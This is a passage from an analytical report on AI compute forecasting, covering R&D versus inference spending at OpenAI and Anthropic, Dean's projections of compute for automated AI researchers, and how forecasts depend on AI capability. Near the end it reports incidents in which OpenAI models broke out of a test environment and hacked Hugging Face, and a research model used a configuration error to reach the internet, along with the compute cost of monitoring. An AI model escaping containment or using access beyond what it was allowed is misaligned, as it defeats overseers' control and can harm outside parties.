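The balance between R&D and inference has since moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. For Anthropic, the best source is the prospectus it published in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used it to calculate the split for the first halves of 2025 and 2026:

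| Company and period | Compute spending | R&D and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | At least 51% | Up to 44% paid, 5% free |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least 66% | Up to 27% paid, 7% free |

Epoch AI, using press reports, puts Anthropic's spending for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60% to 40%. That split falls between those for the two halves in the table.

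OpenAI's inference spending rose more than fourfold in a year, to about $8 billion, while its R&D compute rose less than twofold, as one would expect from a company with fast-growing demand. Inference's share in 2025 would have been as much as 60% if it included the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. It makes sense to leave those chips out of a forecast of training runs, because OpenAI can't reassign them to research.

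Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its spending on compute for paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, while its spending on R&D and internal use rose about fivefold. According to its prospectus, demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute for paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. Anthropic still used about two-thirds of its compute for other things, though using more of it for customers would probably have earned a good deal of money.

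It could do this because its revenue per dollar of total compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company links this to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so that its bill did not change with demand. More efficient models probably helped too. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A forecaster who assumed that inference compute grows in line with revenue would have been wrong by a factor of six.

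Demand for inference is strong across the industry. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that companies are not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record capital spending. According to You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. A shortage makes it more expensive to keep chips for research, but that revenue also pays for next year's research compute.

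McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will overtake training by 2030 and use more than half of all AI compute. An industry average is a poor guide to a single developer, as the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic shows. McKinsey also forecasts that power demand for inference will grow 35% a year. If chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, computing power for inference would grow 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

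A slowdown in demand would free some chips for research, at least for a while. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) notes that the company's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, to a rise from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion, after revenue more than doubled the quarter before. If growth slowed much further, Anthropic would have idle chips but could struggle to pay for them, since it has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute.

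The size of the next model depends more on how a company divides its R&D compute than on how it splits compute between R&D and inference. If R&D took three quarters of OpenAI's planned $50 billion in compute spending for 2026 instead of half, R&D compute would be 1.5 times as large, equivalent to three months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. If final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute, as at MiniMax, instead of 9.6%, they would be 2.4 times as large, equivalent to more than six months of growth.

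### What outsiders can't see

The division within R&D is also the hardest part to observe. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how the company allocates it. The figure of at least 66% includes final runs, experiments, data generation and everything employees do with Claude. If final runs took 9.6–22.6% of that, they cost $0.6–1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, that would pay for 3–7×10²⁶ FLOP across all of Anthropic's models. The published figures don't narrow the 9.6–22.6% range or rule out a share outside it.

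Some of the categories would be hard to separate even with full access to the accounts. A company might test a new training method by having a model generate a million solutions to programming problems, then, if the method works, keep the best solutions as training data for its next release. Those chip-hours could be counted as an experiment, data generation or part of a training run. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI can't cleanly separate their work on frontier AI from their parent companies' other uses of AI.

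The compute figures in Anthropic's prospectus also don't show how much compute goes to automating research. Anthropic could double the compute it gives to AI systems that do research by taking chips from ordinary experiments, and none of those figures would change.

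## How is the compute for automated research projected?

Automated research uses compute to run the AI systems that do the research and to run the experiments those systems launch. Suppose an AI researcher spends an hour rewriting part of a training program, then trains a small model on 64 H100s for a day to see whether the change helps. The hour of work takes about 1.3 H100-hours of research-automation compute on Dean's figures for early 2027, and the test takes more than 1,500 H100-hours of experiment compute.

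The number of AI researchers a company can run depends only on its research-automation compute, the compute used to run them. In AI 2027, the leading company devotes 41% of its compute to AI researchers and experiments together at the end of 2027, but only 6% to running the researchers. Using the 41% figure instead would overestimate the number of researchers almost sevenfold.

### The projected shares

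| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

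Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and his 4% for experiments in 2024 is probably too low. The 1% for running AI researchers covers employees' early use of models such as o1 and o3. To check this figure, he calculates that 1,000 H100s would give each of 1,000 employees about 800,000 tokens a day, or about 16 minutes of generation after allowing for hidden reasoning. That seems reasonable for 2024, but 1,000 H100s are only 0.4% of the company's compute.

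Every category grows in absolute terms because the company's total compute increases 60-fold. The compute used to run AI researchers grows from the equivalent of 2,500 H100s to 900,000. The compute used to serve customers grows from about 80,000 to 2 million, even though its share falls from 33% to 13%. Dean expects that share to fall because the company delays releasing its best models while using them to speed up its own research.

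Experiment compute is projected to grow 22-fold between 2026 and late 2027. The company's total compute grows by a factor of 3.75, and the share used for experiments grows by a factor of 5.8. More than half of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, therefore comes from how the company allocates its chips. A forecaster could accept every figure for chip supply and still reject the projected change in allocation.

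### Why running AI researchers stays at 6%

Dean's reason is that a higher share would give the company plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. In his figures for early 2027, experiments get 14% of 7 million H100e, or about 1 million, which is 3.3 for each of 300,000 AI researchers. For 2024, he assumes 10,000 H100s for experiments and 1,000 employees, or ten each. The AI researchers also think roughly 20 times as fast as people, so for the same amount of thinking they have about one-sixtieth of the experiment compute that the 2024 employees had. If the company doubled the number of AI researchers by taking chips from experiments, each would have only 0.9 H100e, and many could only wait for results.

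A small model shows the logic. It is only an illustration, and Dean doesn't use it. Suppose research output is

xᵅ(1 − x)¹⁻ᵅ

where x is the fraction of research compute that runs AI researchers, and the remaining 1 − x goes to experiments. Output is zero if either gets nothing. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on the researchers: 1% more compute for them raises output by about α%, if experiments stay the same. To find the best split, take the logarithm of the formula and set its derivative to zero:

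α/x = (1 − α)/(1 − x)

The solution is x = α. In late 2027 the researchers get 6 of the 41 percentage points, so α is about 0.15 if the company has chosen the best split. The next table keeps α at 0.15 and varies the split.

| Fraction of research compute that runs AI researchers | Share of the company's total compute | Research output, relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 93% |
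| 15% | 6% | 100% |
| 30% | 12% | 94% |
| 50% | 21% | 76% |
| 90% | 37% | 21% |

The company could run a third as many AI researchers as it would at the best split, or twice as many, and lose no more than 7% of its research output. So even if Dean's reasoning is right, it doesn't single out 6%, and the number of AI researchers is a poor guide to how fast research advances. The model does rule out using most of the research compute to run AI researchers, at least if α is near 0.15. But the 0.15 came from Dean's own split, so it can't be used to confirm that split.

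Dean's table doesn't fit a single α either. The same calculation gives 0.4 for 2026 and 0.3 for early 2027, but with a constant α the best split would never change. One explanation for 2026 is that people still do much of the research, and the formula leaves them out. During 2027, each chip can do more research work because the AI models become smaller and more capable. If that extra work can't easily replace experiments, the company should use a smaller fraction of its chips to run AI researchers. Under the formula, the extra work can replace experiments just easily enough to keep the split the same. The explanation for 2027 therefore depends on how strongly experiments limit research, which is a separate question.

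### From a compute budget to a number of AI workers

Dean estimates that the leading company will run 300,000 AI researchers in early 2027. He starts from 6% of 7 million H100e, or about 400,000 H100e. He assumes the company will run the researchers on its own inference chip, which he expects AI to help design. Each chip would have the processing performance of 100 H100s, 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and a memory bandwidth of 720 TB per second, 200 times the H100's. At that processing performance, 400,000 H100e is equivalent to 4,000 of these chips.

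Dean next estimates the size of the model. He projects a training run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. If developers scale parameters and training tokens equally, the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute, which here means about 32-fold. Dean multiplies an estimate of 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, a later and smaller model than GPT-4, by this factor to get 6.3 trillion, which he rounds up to 10 trillion. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the model would take up 5 TB.

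That leaves 12.8 TB on a single chip. Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, so 11 TB remain for the conversations or tasks the model is working on. For each token of a task's text, the stored results are two sets of numbers in every layer, called keys and values. Dean assumes an average of 20,000 tokens per task, 250 layers and a width of 50,000 numbers per layer. A dense model with these dimensions would have roughly 7.5 trillion parameters, so they suit the model he has in mind. The stored context for one task is then

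20,000 tokens × 50,000 numbers × 250 layers × 2 × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes

At that size, 11 TB would hold the context of only 44 tasks. Dean arrives at 440 because, in a footnote, he multiplies the context size by 0.1 to account for grouped-query attention. With this technique, several parts of the attention mechanism share the same stored keys and values, which reduces the context to 25 GB per task. Such sharing is common in large models, and a tenfold reduction is plausible. The number of tasks a chip handles at once is its batch size, and Dean counts each task as one copy of the AI researcher.

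To produce one token for every copy, the chip has to read the 5 TB of parameters and the 11 TB of stored context. It reads 720 TB per second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. The company can make the copies faster by spreading one instance of the model over several chips, which share the reading, and giving that instance fewer tasks. The table applies Dean's method to all 4,000 chips.

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
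|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip per instance, batch of 440 | 1.76 million | 45 | 79 million |
| 4 chips per instance, batch of 300 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| 10 chips per instance, batch of 10 | 4,000 | 1,350 | 5.4 million |

Dean works through the arrangements with one chip and ten chips, then assumes the company will want a balance between the number of copies and their speed. He doesn't say which arrangement gives his figure for early 2027, but four chips and a batch of 300 reproduce it exactly. At 2,880 TB per second, each instance reads its 5 TB of parameters and 7.5 TB of context 230 times a second. With 300 tasks each, 1,000 instances make 300,000 copies.

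Running 300,000 faster copies instead of 1.76 million reduces total output by only 13%, because the chips still use each reading of the parameters for hundreds of tasks. With a batch of 10 tasks, the chips would read nearly as much data for far fewer tokens. Faster copies are useful in research when each step depends on the result of the one before. These totals assume that communication between chips takes no time, which becomes less realistic as each copy is spread over more chips.

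### How firm is the figure of 300,000?

The number of copies is sensitive to assumptions unrelated to how many chips exist. Each row below changes one assumption but keeps the speed at 230 tokens per second and the number of chips per instance at four.

| Changed assumption | Copies in early 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 300,000 |
| 6.3 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion | 370,000 |
| 100,000 tokens of context instead of 20,000 | 60,000 |
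| 8-bit numbers instead of 4-bit | 50,000 |
| No sharing of stored keys and values | 30,000 |

The context length is probably the weakest assumption. An AI researcher working on a task for hours reads code, error messages and experimental results, and can easily exceed 20,000 tokens unless it regularly discards or summarises old material.

Dean's figure of 17.8 TB for the chip's memory is also doubtful, because the 360 memory stacks he gives it, at 24 GB each, add up to only 8.6 TB. That would reduce the largest batch on one chip from 440 to about 74. The estimate of 300,000 copies would not change, because four chips would have 35 TB between them and need only 12.5 TB for the parameters and context.

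The arithmetic is a more serious problem. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters needs 1.4×10²¹ FLOP per second to process 69 million tokens a second. If the chips are four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, that is 86% of their peak speed, far above the utilisation that large training runs achieve. At 30% utilisation, the chips could run only about 100,000 copies at the same speed. The problem disappears if the model is a mixture of experts. In Dean's example of one, only 2.5 trillion parameters are active for each token, so it needs a quarter of the arithmetic, or about 22% of peak. But his description of the model doesn't specify whether it is dense or a mixture of experts.

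Dean's figures for the end of 2027 are less consistent. His table gives 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second, while his summary gives about a million at 500 words per second, which is at least twice the output. Both estimates cover only how much text the copies can produce. How much research they do also depends on how capable they are, and Dean takes their capability from the scenario.

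### What AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on their own automated research in September 2026. None of the figures below gives the share of a company's total compute used to run AI researchers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates compute. To measure AI's share of the research, Anthropic created the R&D Automation Index. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led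 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5.

Anthropic's index measures the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads, which can't be converted into a share of compute. An AI agent might lead a week of routine debugging on a fraction of a chip while a person designs an experiment that uses thousands of chips. Anthropic used AI to classify the work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings, but the 26% figure itself could easily be wrong.

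Anthropic's count of agents is more useful for forecasting compute. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each needed as much memory bandwidth as in Dean's calculation for early 2027, together they would need the bandwidth of about 80,000 H100s. That would be around 3% of Anthropic's compute, if the 1.19 million H100e it used at the end of 2025 had grown fourfold a year. Dean projects 4% for the leading company in 2026.

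The true share may well be lower. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Divided among 30,000 agents, that is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. One of Dean's copies would produce over 18,000 tokens in that time, so most agents probably generate text much more slowly than his copies or spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. However, the count leaves out Anthropic's other platforms.

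The compute figures in Anthropic's post are easy to misread. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out. This 6% has nothing to do with Dean's. The two numbers do imply an upper limit, though, if the research that AI carried out is part of the total. Safety work by AI can't use more compute than all safety work, so if AI-run research takes a fraction f of research compute,

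0.12 × f ≤ 0.06

and f is at most about one half. That is a loose limit, and it may cover the experiments that the agents launch as well as the agents themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. At that ratio, OpenAI would need about 30,000 researchers to match Anthropic's agent count, far more than it has. Either Anthropic uses many more agents per researcher, or the two companies define a working agent differently.

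OpenAI's spending figures allow a rough estimate of the share of its compute that its researchers use for inference. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If usage follows a log-normal distribution, which is common for such skewed data, the average is about $3,800 a day, or $3.8 million for every 1,000 researchers. OpenAI planned to spend $137 million a day on compute in 2026. If serving a token costs OpenAI half of what it charges, 1,000 researchers would use 1.4% of its compute, and it would take about 3,000 to match Dean's 4% for 2026. OpenAI doesn't state how many researchers it has, and it counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher.

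The number of experiments per active experimenter also grew, reaching a record in August 2026, though OpenAI notes that it had much more compute than in 2025. It expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. Events that month suggest that researchers already wanted more chips than they had. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work with its new Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This supports Dean's view that a company would want more compute for experiments, but one week at one company isn't enough to estimate how much more.

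People's time also limits how many agents a company can use, and Dean's split of compute between AI researchers and experiments doesn't account for this. At OpenAI, a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. At Anthropic, human review of code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a company gains little from running more agents, however much experiment compute it has. The limit on people's time could therefore keep the share of compute for running AI researchers low in 2026, which is a different reason from the one Dean gives for 2027.

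METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research, and its findings, published in November 2026, give some idea of what the agents contribute. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI, which people used mainly as an assistant. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

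The gap between a 12-fold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress is a reason not to count each agent as an extra researcher. The gap may exist partly because employees overestimate the help they get, as people often do in informal polls, and partly because faster coding doesn't speed up an experiment that takes a week to run. Outsiders can't determine how much each explains. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check.

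Regular disclosures could supply the missing compute share. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a log that records the chip-hours, user and model for every workload, and lists internal inference separately from R&D. An auditor with that log could measure how much compute goes to running AI researchers. The public might still not learn the figure, because the paper's example disclosure combines all capabilities research into a single number, 66%.

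## Which parts of the forecast assume that capable AI exists?

Some of the numbers in Dean's forecast depend on AI taking over AI research during 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario. Dean calls his estimates of chip production and of who uses the chips "relatively informed and independent" of the scenario. He calls the rest "far more conditional" on the scenario's rapid progress. These cover how the leading company divides its compute, how many AI systems it runs as researchers, and its training runs, costs and revenue.

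Each part of Dean's forecast also has a status line, and these group the parts differently. Only the division of compute is marked as a best guess. The estimates of AI researchers and revenue are marked "uncertain but informed", as is chip production. Both groupings can be right, because an estimate can rest on good evidence and still depend on a condition. For example, Dean calculates the number of AI researchers from the memory and speed of chips, which are well known, but no company would run 300,000 copies of a model that couldn't do research. Anyone who read only the status lines would think this number was as reliable as the number of chips.

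The table sorts the forecast's inputs by what they assume about AI and by roughly how soon they would become inaccurate if AI stopped improving.

| Input | What it assumes about AI ability | How soon it would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on order and data centres under construction | Nothing beyond today's models | Hardly at all |
| New orders for chips and data centres | Better models keep raising revenue | 6 months to 2 years |
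| New capacity in chip factories | The same, for longer | 2 years for upgrades, 4–5 for new factories |
| The leading company's share of the world's chips | Its models earn enough to outbid other buyers | 12–18 months |
| Extra chip efficiency in 2027 | AI can help design chips | When the new designs reach production |
| Revenue of $140 billion in 2027 | Companies can sell AI agents as remote workers | Within a few quarters |
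| Share of compute for experiments | AI does so much of the research that experiments become scarce | Within weeks |
| Share for running AI researchers | AI can do research with little help | Within weeks |
| Smaller share for customers | The best models are more useful inside the company than on sale | Within weeks |

### If AI stopped improving tomorrow

If the best models stopped improving in late 2026, and neither larger training runs nor new methods helped, chips would still keep arriving for some time. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, just getting the equipment to upgrade a chip factory takes 12 to 18 months, so upgrades ordered in 2026 would still be adding to output in 2028. Revenue would probably keep growing for a while too, because many firms are not yet using what existing models can do.

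A company can reassign its chips much faster than it can cancel a factory. Dean projects that the share of compute for customers will fall from 28% in 2026 to 13% in late 2027. That makes sense only while the models the company holds back are better than the ones it sells, because otherwise holding them back would only lose money. The projected rise in the share for experiments, from 6% to 35%, similarly depends on automated researchers that produce more ideas than the company can test. If the company kept its 2026 allocation, it would use 4.2 million of its 15 million H100e for customers instead of 2 million, and 0.9 million for experiments instead of 5.3 million.

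The way the company divides its chips in 2026 also wouldn't last if AI progress stalled. Training runs take 40% of the chips, and the company would have little reason to pay for runs that no longer produced better models. Some of those chips would go to serving customers, and others might go to experiments as researchers looked for ways to restart progress. Experiment compute could therefore rise for a reason unrelated to automation.

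Dean's projection that the training share will fall from 40% to 20% also depends on the scenario. In it, the company wants its new chips for research and, for security, avoids copying the model's weights (its trained parameters) to more sites. The security concern matters only if the model is worth stealing.

Some of these shifts could happen with less capable AI than the scenario describes. The share of Anthropic's compute that serves paying customers seems to have fallen in the year to early 2026, though the company kept releasing new models and people still directed most of its research. A company that expects progress can therefore move chips to research well before AI automates that research.

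### Are the supply figures really independent?

*Europe 2031* states that Dean's supply forecast "does not presuppose" the AI Futures Project's other predictions about AI progress. This is nearly true of his calculations. Dean projects wafers, packaging and memory from suppliers' plans and past growth, and only one of his production figures explicitly depends on the scenario.

That figure is the gain in chip efficiency that Dean expects in 2027 from chips that AI helps to design. He keeps it small because efficiency gains are getting harder to achieve and he expects most automated research to go into other things. This gain brings the growth of the chip stock forward by only about three weeks.

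Automated chip design matters more for the number of AI researchers, because Dean calculates that number for an in-house inference chip. That chip has more than twice the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 for the same processing performance. If the company had to use B200s, its 400,000 H100e could produce less than half as much text.

But people must have designed most of this chip, because Dean has 4,000 of the chips running AI researchers in the first quarter of 2027, and the scenario's AI automates coding only in March. He also expects hardware invented in mid or late 2027 to come into wide use in 2028. As early signs of the chip, he cites OpenAI's hiring of experienced designers of Google's TPUs and its plan to design its first chip in 2025. An in-house inference chip is therefore plausible without AI designers, and would be useful for serving customers even if AI stopped improving.

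The forecast also depends on capable AI through investment, which is a larger dependence but a less visible one. Dean expects growth in spending on chips to come from AI developers whose revenues reach tens of billions of dollars a year. His estimates of who gets the chips also depend on revenue. In his forecast, Meta's share of the world's chips falls from 12% to 9% because its models earn too little to justify building as fast as its rivals. The leading company spends about $90 billion on its own data centres, which Dean considers consistent with annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of 2026.

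The figures for Google also depend on the company's expectations for AI. Dean assumes that Google used about 30% of its AI compute in 2024 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, and that it will use 90% in 2027. Google's AGI work would then use 16% of the world's compute, up from 6%. If Google still used 30%, the share would be about 5%, roughly a third of Dean's projection, even if Google owned as many chips as he projects.

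Better models bring in more revenue, revenue pays for chips, and chips help produce better models. Investors are unlikely to pay for many rounds of this cycle in advance. According to Epoch AI, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

The supply forecast is therefore fairly independent of future AI progress only until existing orders are filled. In April 2025, Dean was forecasting 32 months ahead, and he expected more than half of the chips in his end-of-2027 total to be made that year. Buyers had not yet ordered most of those chips. So his headline figure of 100 million H100e already depended on AI continuing to improve, or at least on investors believing that it would.

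So far the condition has held. Dean projected revenue of $45 billion for the leading company in 2026. Anthropic will probably exceed that, since its revenue was $28.4 billion in the second and third quarters alone. Dean's forecast of $140 billion for 2027 is less secure. Replying to readers under the name romeo, he defended it as possibly conservative if AI progresses as in the scenario, but agreed that it would not be a good median forecast without that condition. He explained that AI 2027 is a modal forecast, meaning a plausible story from the faster side of what the team expected.

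In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that companies had a reason not to rush to buy Nvidia's Rubin chips, because the much larger Rubin Ultra would follow about a year later. Dean agreed, but said that this part of his forecast "starts to be affected somewhat by the intelligence explosion", the rapid self-improvement of AI in the scenario. A company that urgently needs chips for experiments and automated researchers won't wait a year for better ones. The hardware demand he forecasts for late 2027 therefore depends partly on the scenario.

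The further ahead a forecast extends, the more it depends on capable AI existing. Suppose chip production reaches Dean's figure for 2027, then stays at 60 million H100e a year because revenue no longer justifies expansion. The stock would reach 280 million H100e at the end of 2030, compared with 660 million if production grew as he expects. *Europe 2031* extends a year further than Dean's forecast, so treating supply as independent of AI progress is less justified there.

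### Is the forecast circular?

A forecast that uses AI capability to project compute, and compute to project AI capability, sounds circular. It isn't if the forecaster calculates one period at a time:

revenue this year = f(capability this year)

compute next year = g(compute this year, revenue this year)

capability next year = h(capability this year, compute this year, how the company divides it)

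Everything on the right is known by the time it is needed, so a forecaster can start with today's figures and work forwards. Population forecasts work the same way, because the number of births depends on the number of adults, who were born earlier. Investors act on what they expect AI to do later, but those expectations exist today, so a model can include them as another input.

Using the projected compute as evidence for the projected capability would be circular. Dean chose how to divide the compute to suit a company whose AI reaches the scenario's milestones, rather than calculating the shares with a loop like this one. The 35% for experiments in late 2027 is what a company might choose once it has automated research, so it can't be a reason to expect automated research by then.

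Even without circular reasoning, errors accumulate when compute affects later revenue. Suppose a forecaster overestimates revenue by 10%, and so overestimates the compute it pays for by 10%. Without feedback from compute to revenue, the error would stay at 10%. But if each pass from revenue to compute and back multiplies the error by 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, it grows to 15% after one pass, 24% after two and 38% after three. The factor of 1.5 is only illustrative, and an initial underestimate would compound in the same way.

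Lead times slow this feedback loop. If the loop from revenue to new chips and back to revenue takes one to two years, an error compounds once or twice in a two-year forecast and up to five times in a five-year one. Errors in how compute is divided compound faster, because companies can reassign chips within weeks. Dean raises the share of compute used for experiments by seven percentage points every quarter in 2027 as the AI becomes more capable. If the milestones came six months late, that share would be 21% at the end of the year instead of 35%. The company would then use about 3.2 million H100e for experiments instead of 5.3 million, which would delay the next milestones further.

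### What other models leave out

Most models of AI timelines take compute growth as given, which avoids the loop. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, with growth then slowing gradually to 1.25-fold in 2058. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, but compute grows about 1.9-fold that year whether or not AI has transformed research. Kwa notes that his model ignores effects on the wider economy that would feed back into AI.

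A forecast that uses a fixed growth rate for compute still makes an assumption about AI capability. Compute grew quickly in recent years partly because models improved and brought in revenue, so extending the trend assumes that this will continue. Because the rate is fixed, the projected growth in chips would be the same whether AI stalled or sped up the economy.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which estimates when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research, also takes compute as given. It leaves out automated hardware research, automated chip production and automation of the wider economy. Its forecasters use their judgement to adjust for these omissions. Eli Lifland, for example, used the model to estimate a 43% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at almost everything) within three years.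 He raised this to 60%, largely because of the missing hardware and economic effects. Hardware takes longer to change than software, but he thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update still left these effects out. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, accounted for them by capping the time between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. In each simulation he used a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap, with equal probability. He also noted that the model's input series dated from December 2025, although he had since come to expect higher spending on AI infrastructure. Both forecasters' corrections are reasonable, but they are large guesses about the part of the forecast where compute and capability affect each other most.

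*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a narrower estimate of how far time horizons would fall behind their trend if compute grew more slowly. It assumes that there is no "software-only singularity", a period in which AI improves itself rapidly without needing more chips. This assumption excludes the case in which the link between compute and progress would be weakest.

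Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) covers the full loop in which investment pays for compute, compute makes AI more capable, AI automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own expectations, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. One result is that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today, which Epoch AI calls dubious. GATE does not explicitly model the years it takes to build data centres and factories, so money turns into compute too easily in the model.

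Taking compute as given is reasonable for the next year or two, when existing orders largely determine supply. Ignoring AI's effect on supply becomes a serious flaw in forecasts for the 2030s, especially if AI can automate chip design and construction. Epoch AI thinks robots and AI-optimised designs might shorten lead times, but calls this very speculative.

### Companies can choose to slow down

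Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecast dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The dates therefore leave out any delay from regulation or a voluntary pause, and someone who wants to know when a capability will actually arrive has to add an estimate of that delay. The project's earlier documents implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, though some of its forecasters had assumed none.

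OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

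In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had AI agents search for other ways out of its research systems, and they found several. OpenAI had also suspended the use of its frontier models inside the company, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

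Together these pauses lasted about 25 days, which is short compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. If all training had stopped for that long and then resumed at the usual rate of growth, runs on the fivefold trend would be about 10% smaller at any later date. The real effect on training compute was probably less, because the August pause covered only some training. Chips also kept arriving, so OpenAI could make later runs larger.

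The suspension of internal inference bears more directly on the compute for automated research, because for 11 days OpenAI's best models could do no research for the company, however many chips it had. Dean's 6% for running AI researchers therefore assumes that the models are capable enough to be useful and that the company trusts them enough to use them.

Supervising the models takes compute too. Dean assumes that a monitoring model using a tenth as much compute checks half of all text, which adds 5% to inference compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The figures cover different work, since OpenAI requires this monitoring mainly for training, tests and tool use by its stronger models, but those models are the ones that would do automated research. If every AI researcher needed 20% more compute for monitoring, the compute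 for Dean's 300,000 AI researchers would be enough for 250,000.

OpenAI paused because its models had become good at hacking. Greater capability can therefore slow the use of compute, as well as attract money to buy more of it. Neither Dean's table nor the AI Futures Project's dates include this effect. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down, and Dean labels his compute shares for the last quarter of 2027 "racing".

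## How is a compute forecast turned into a date?

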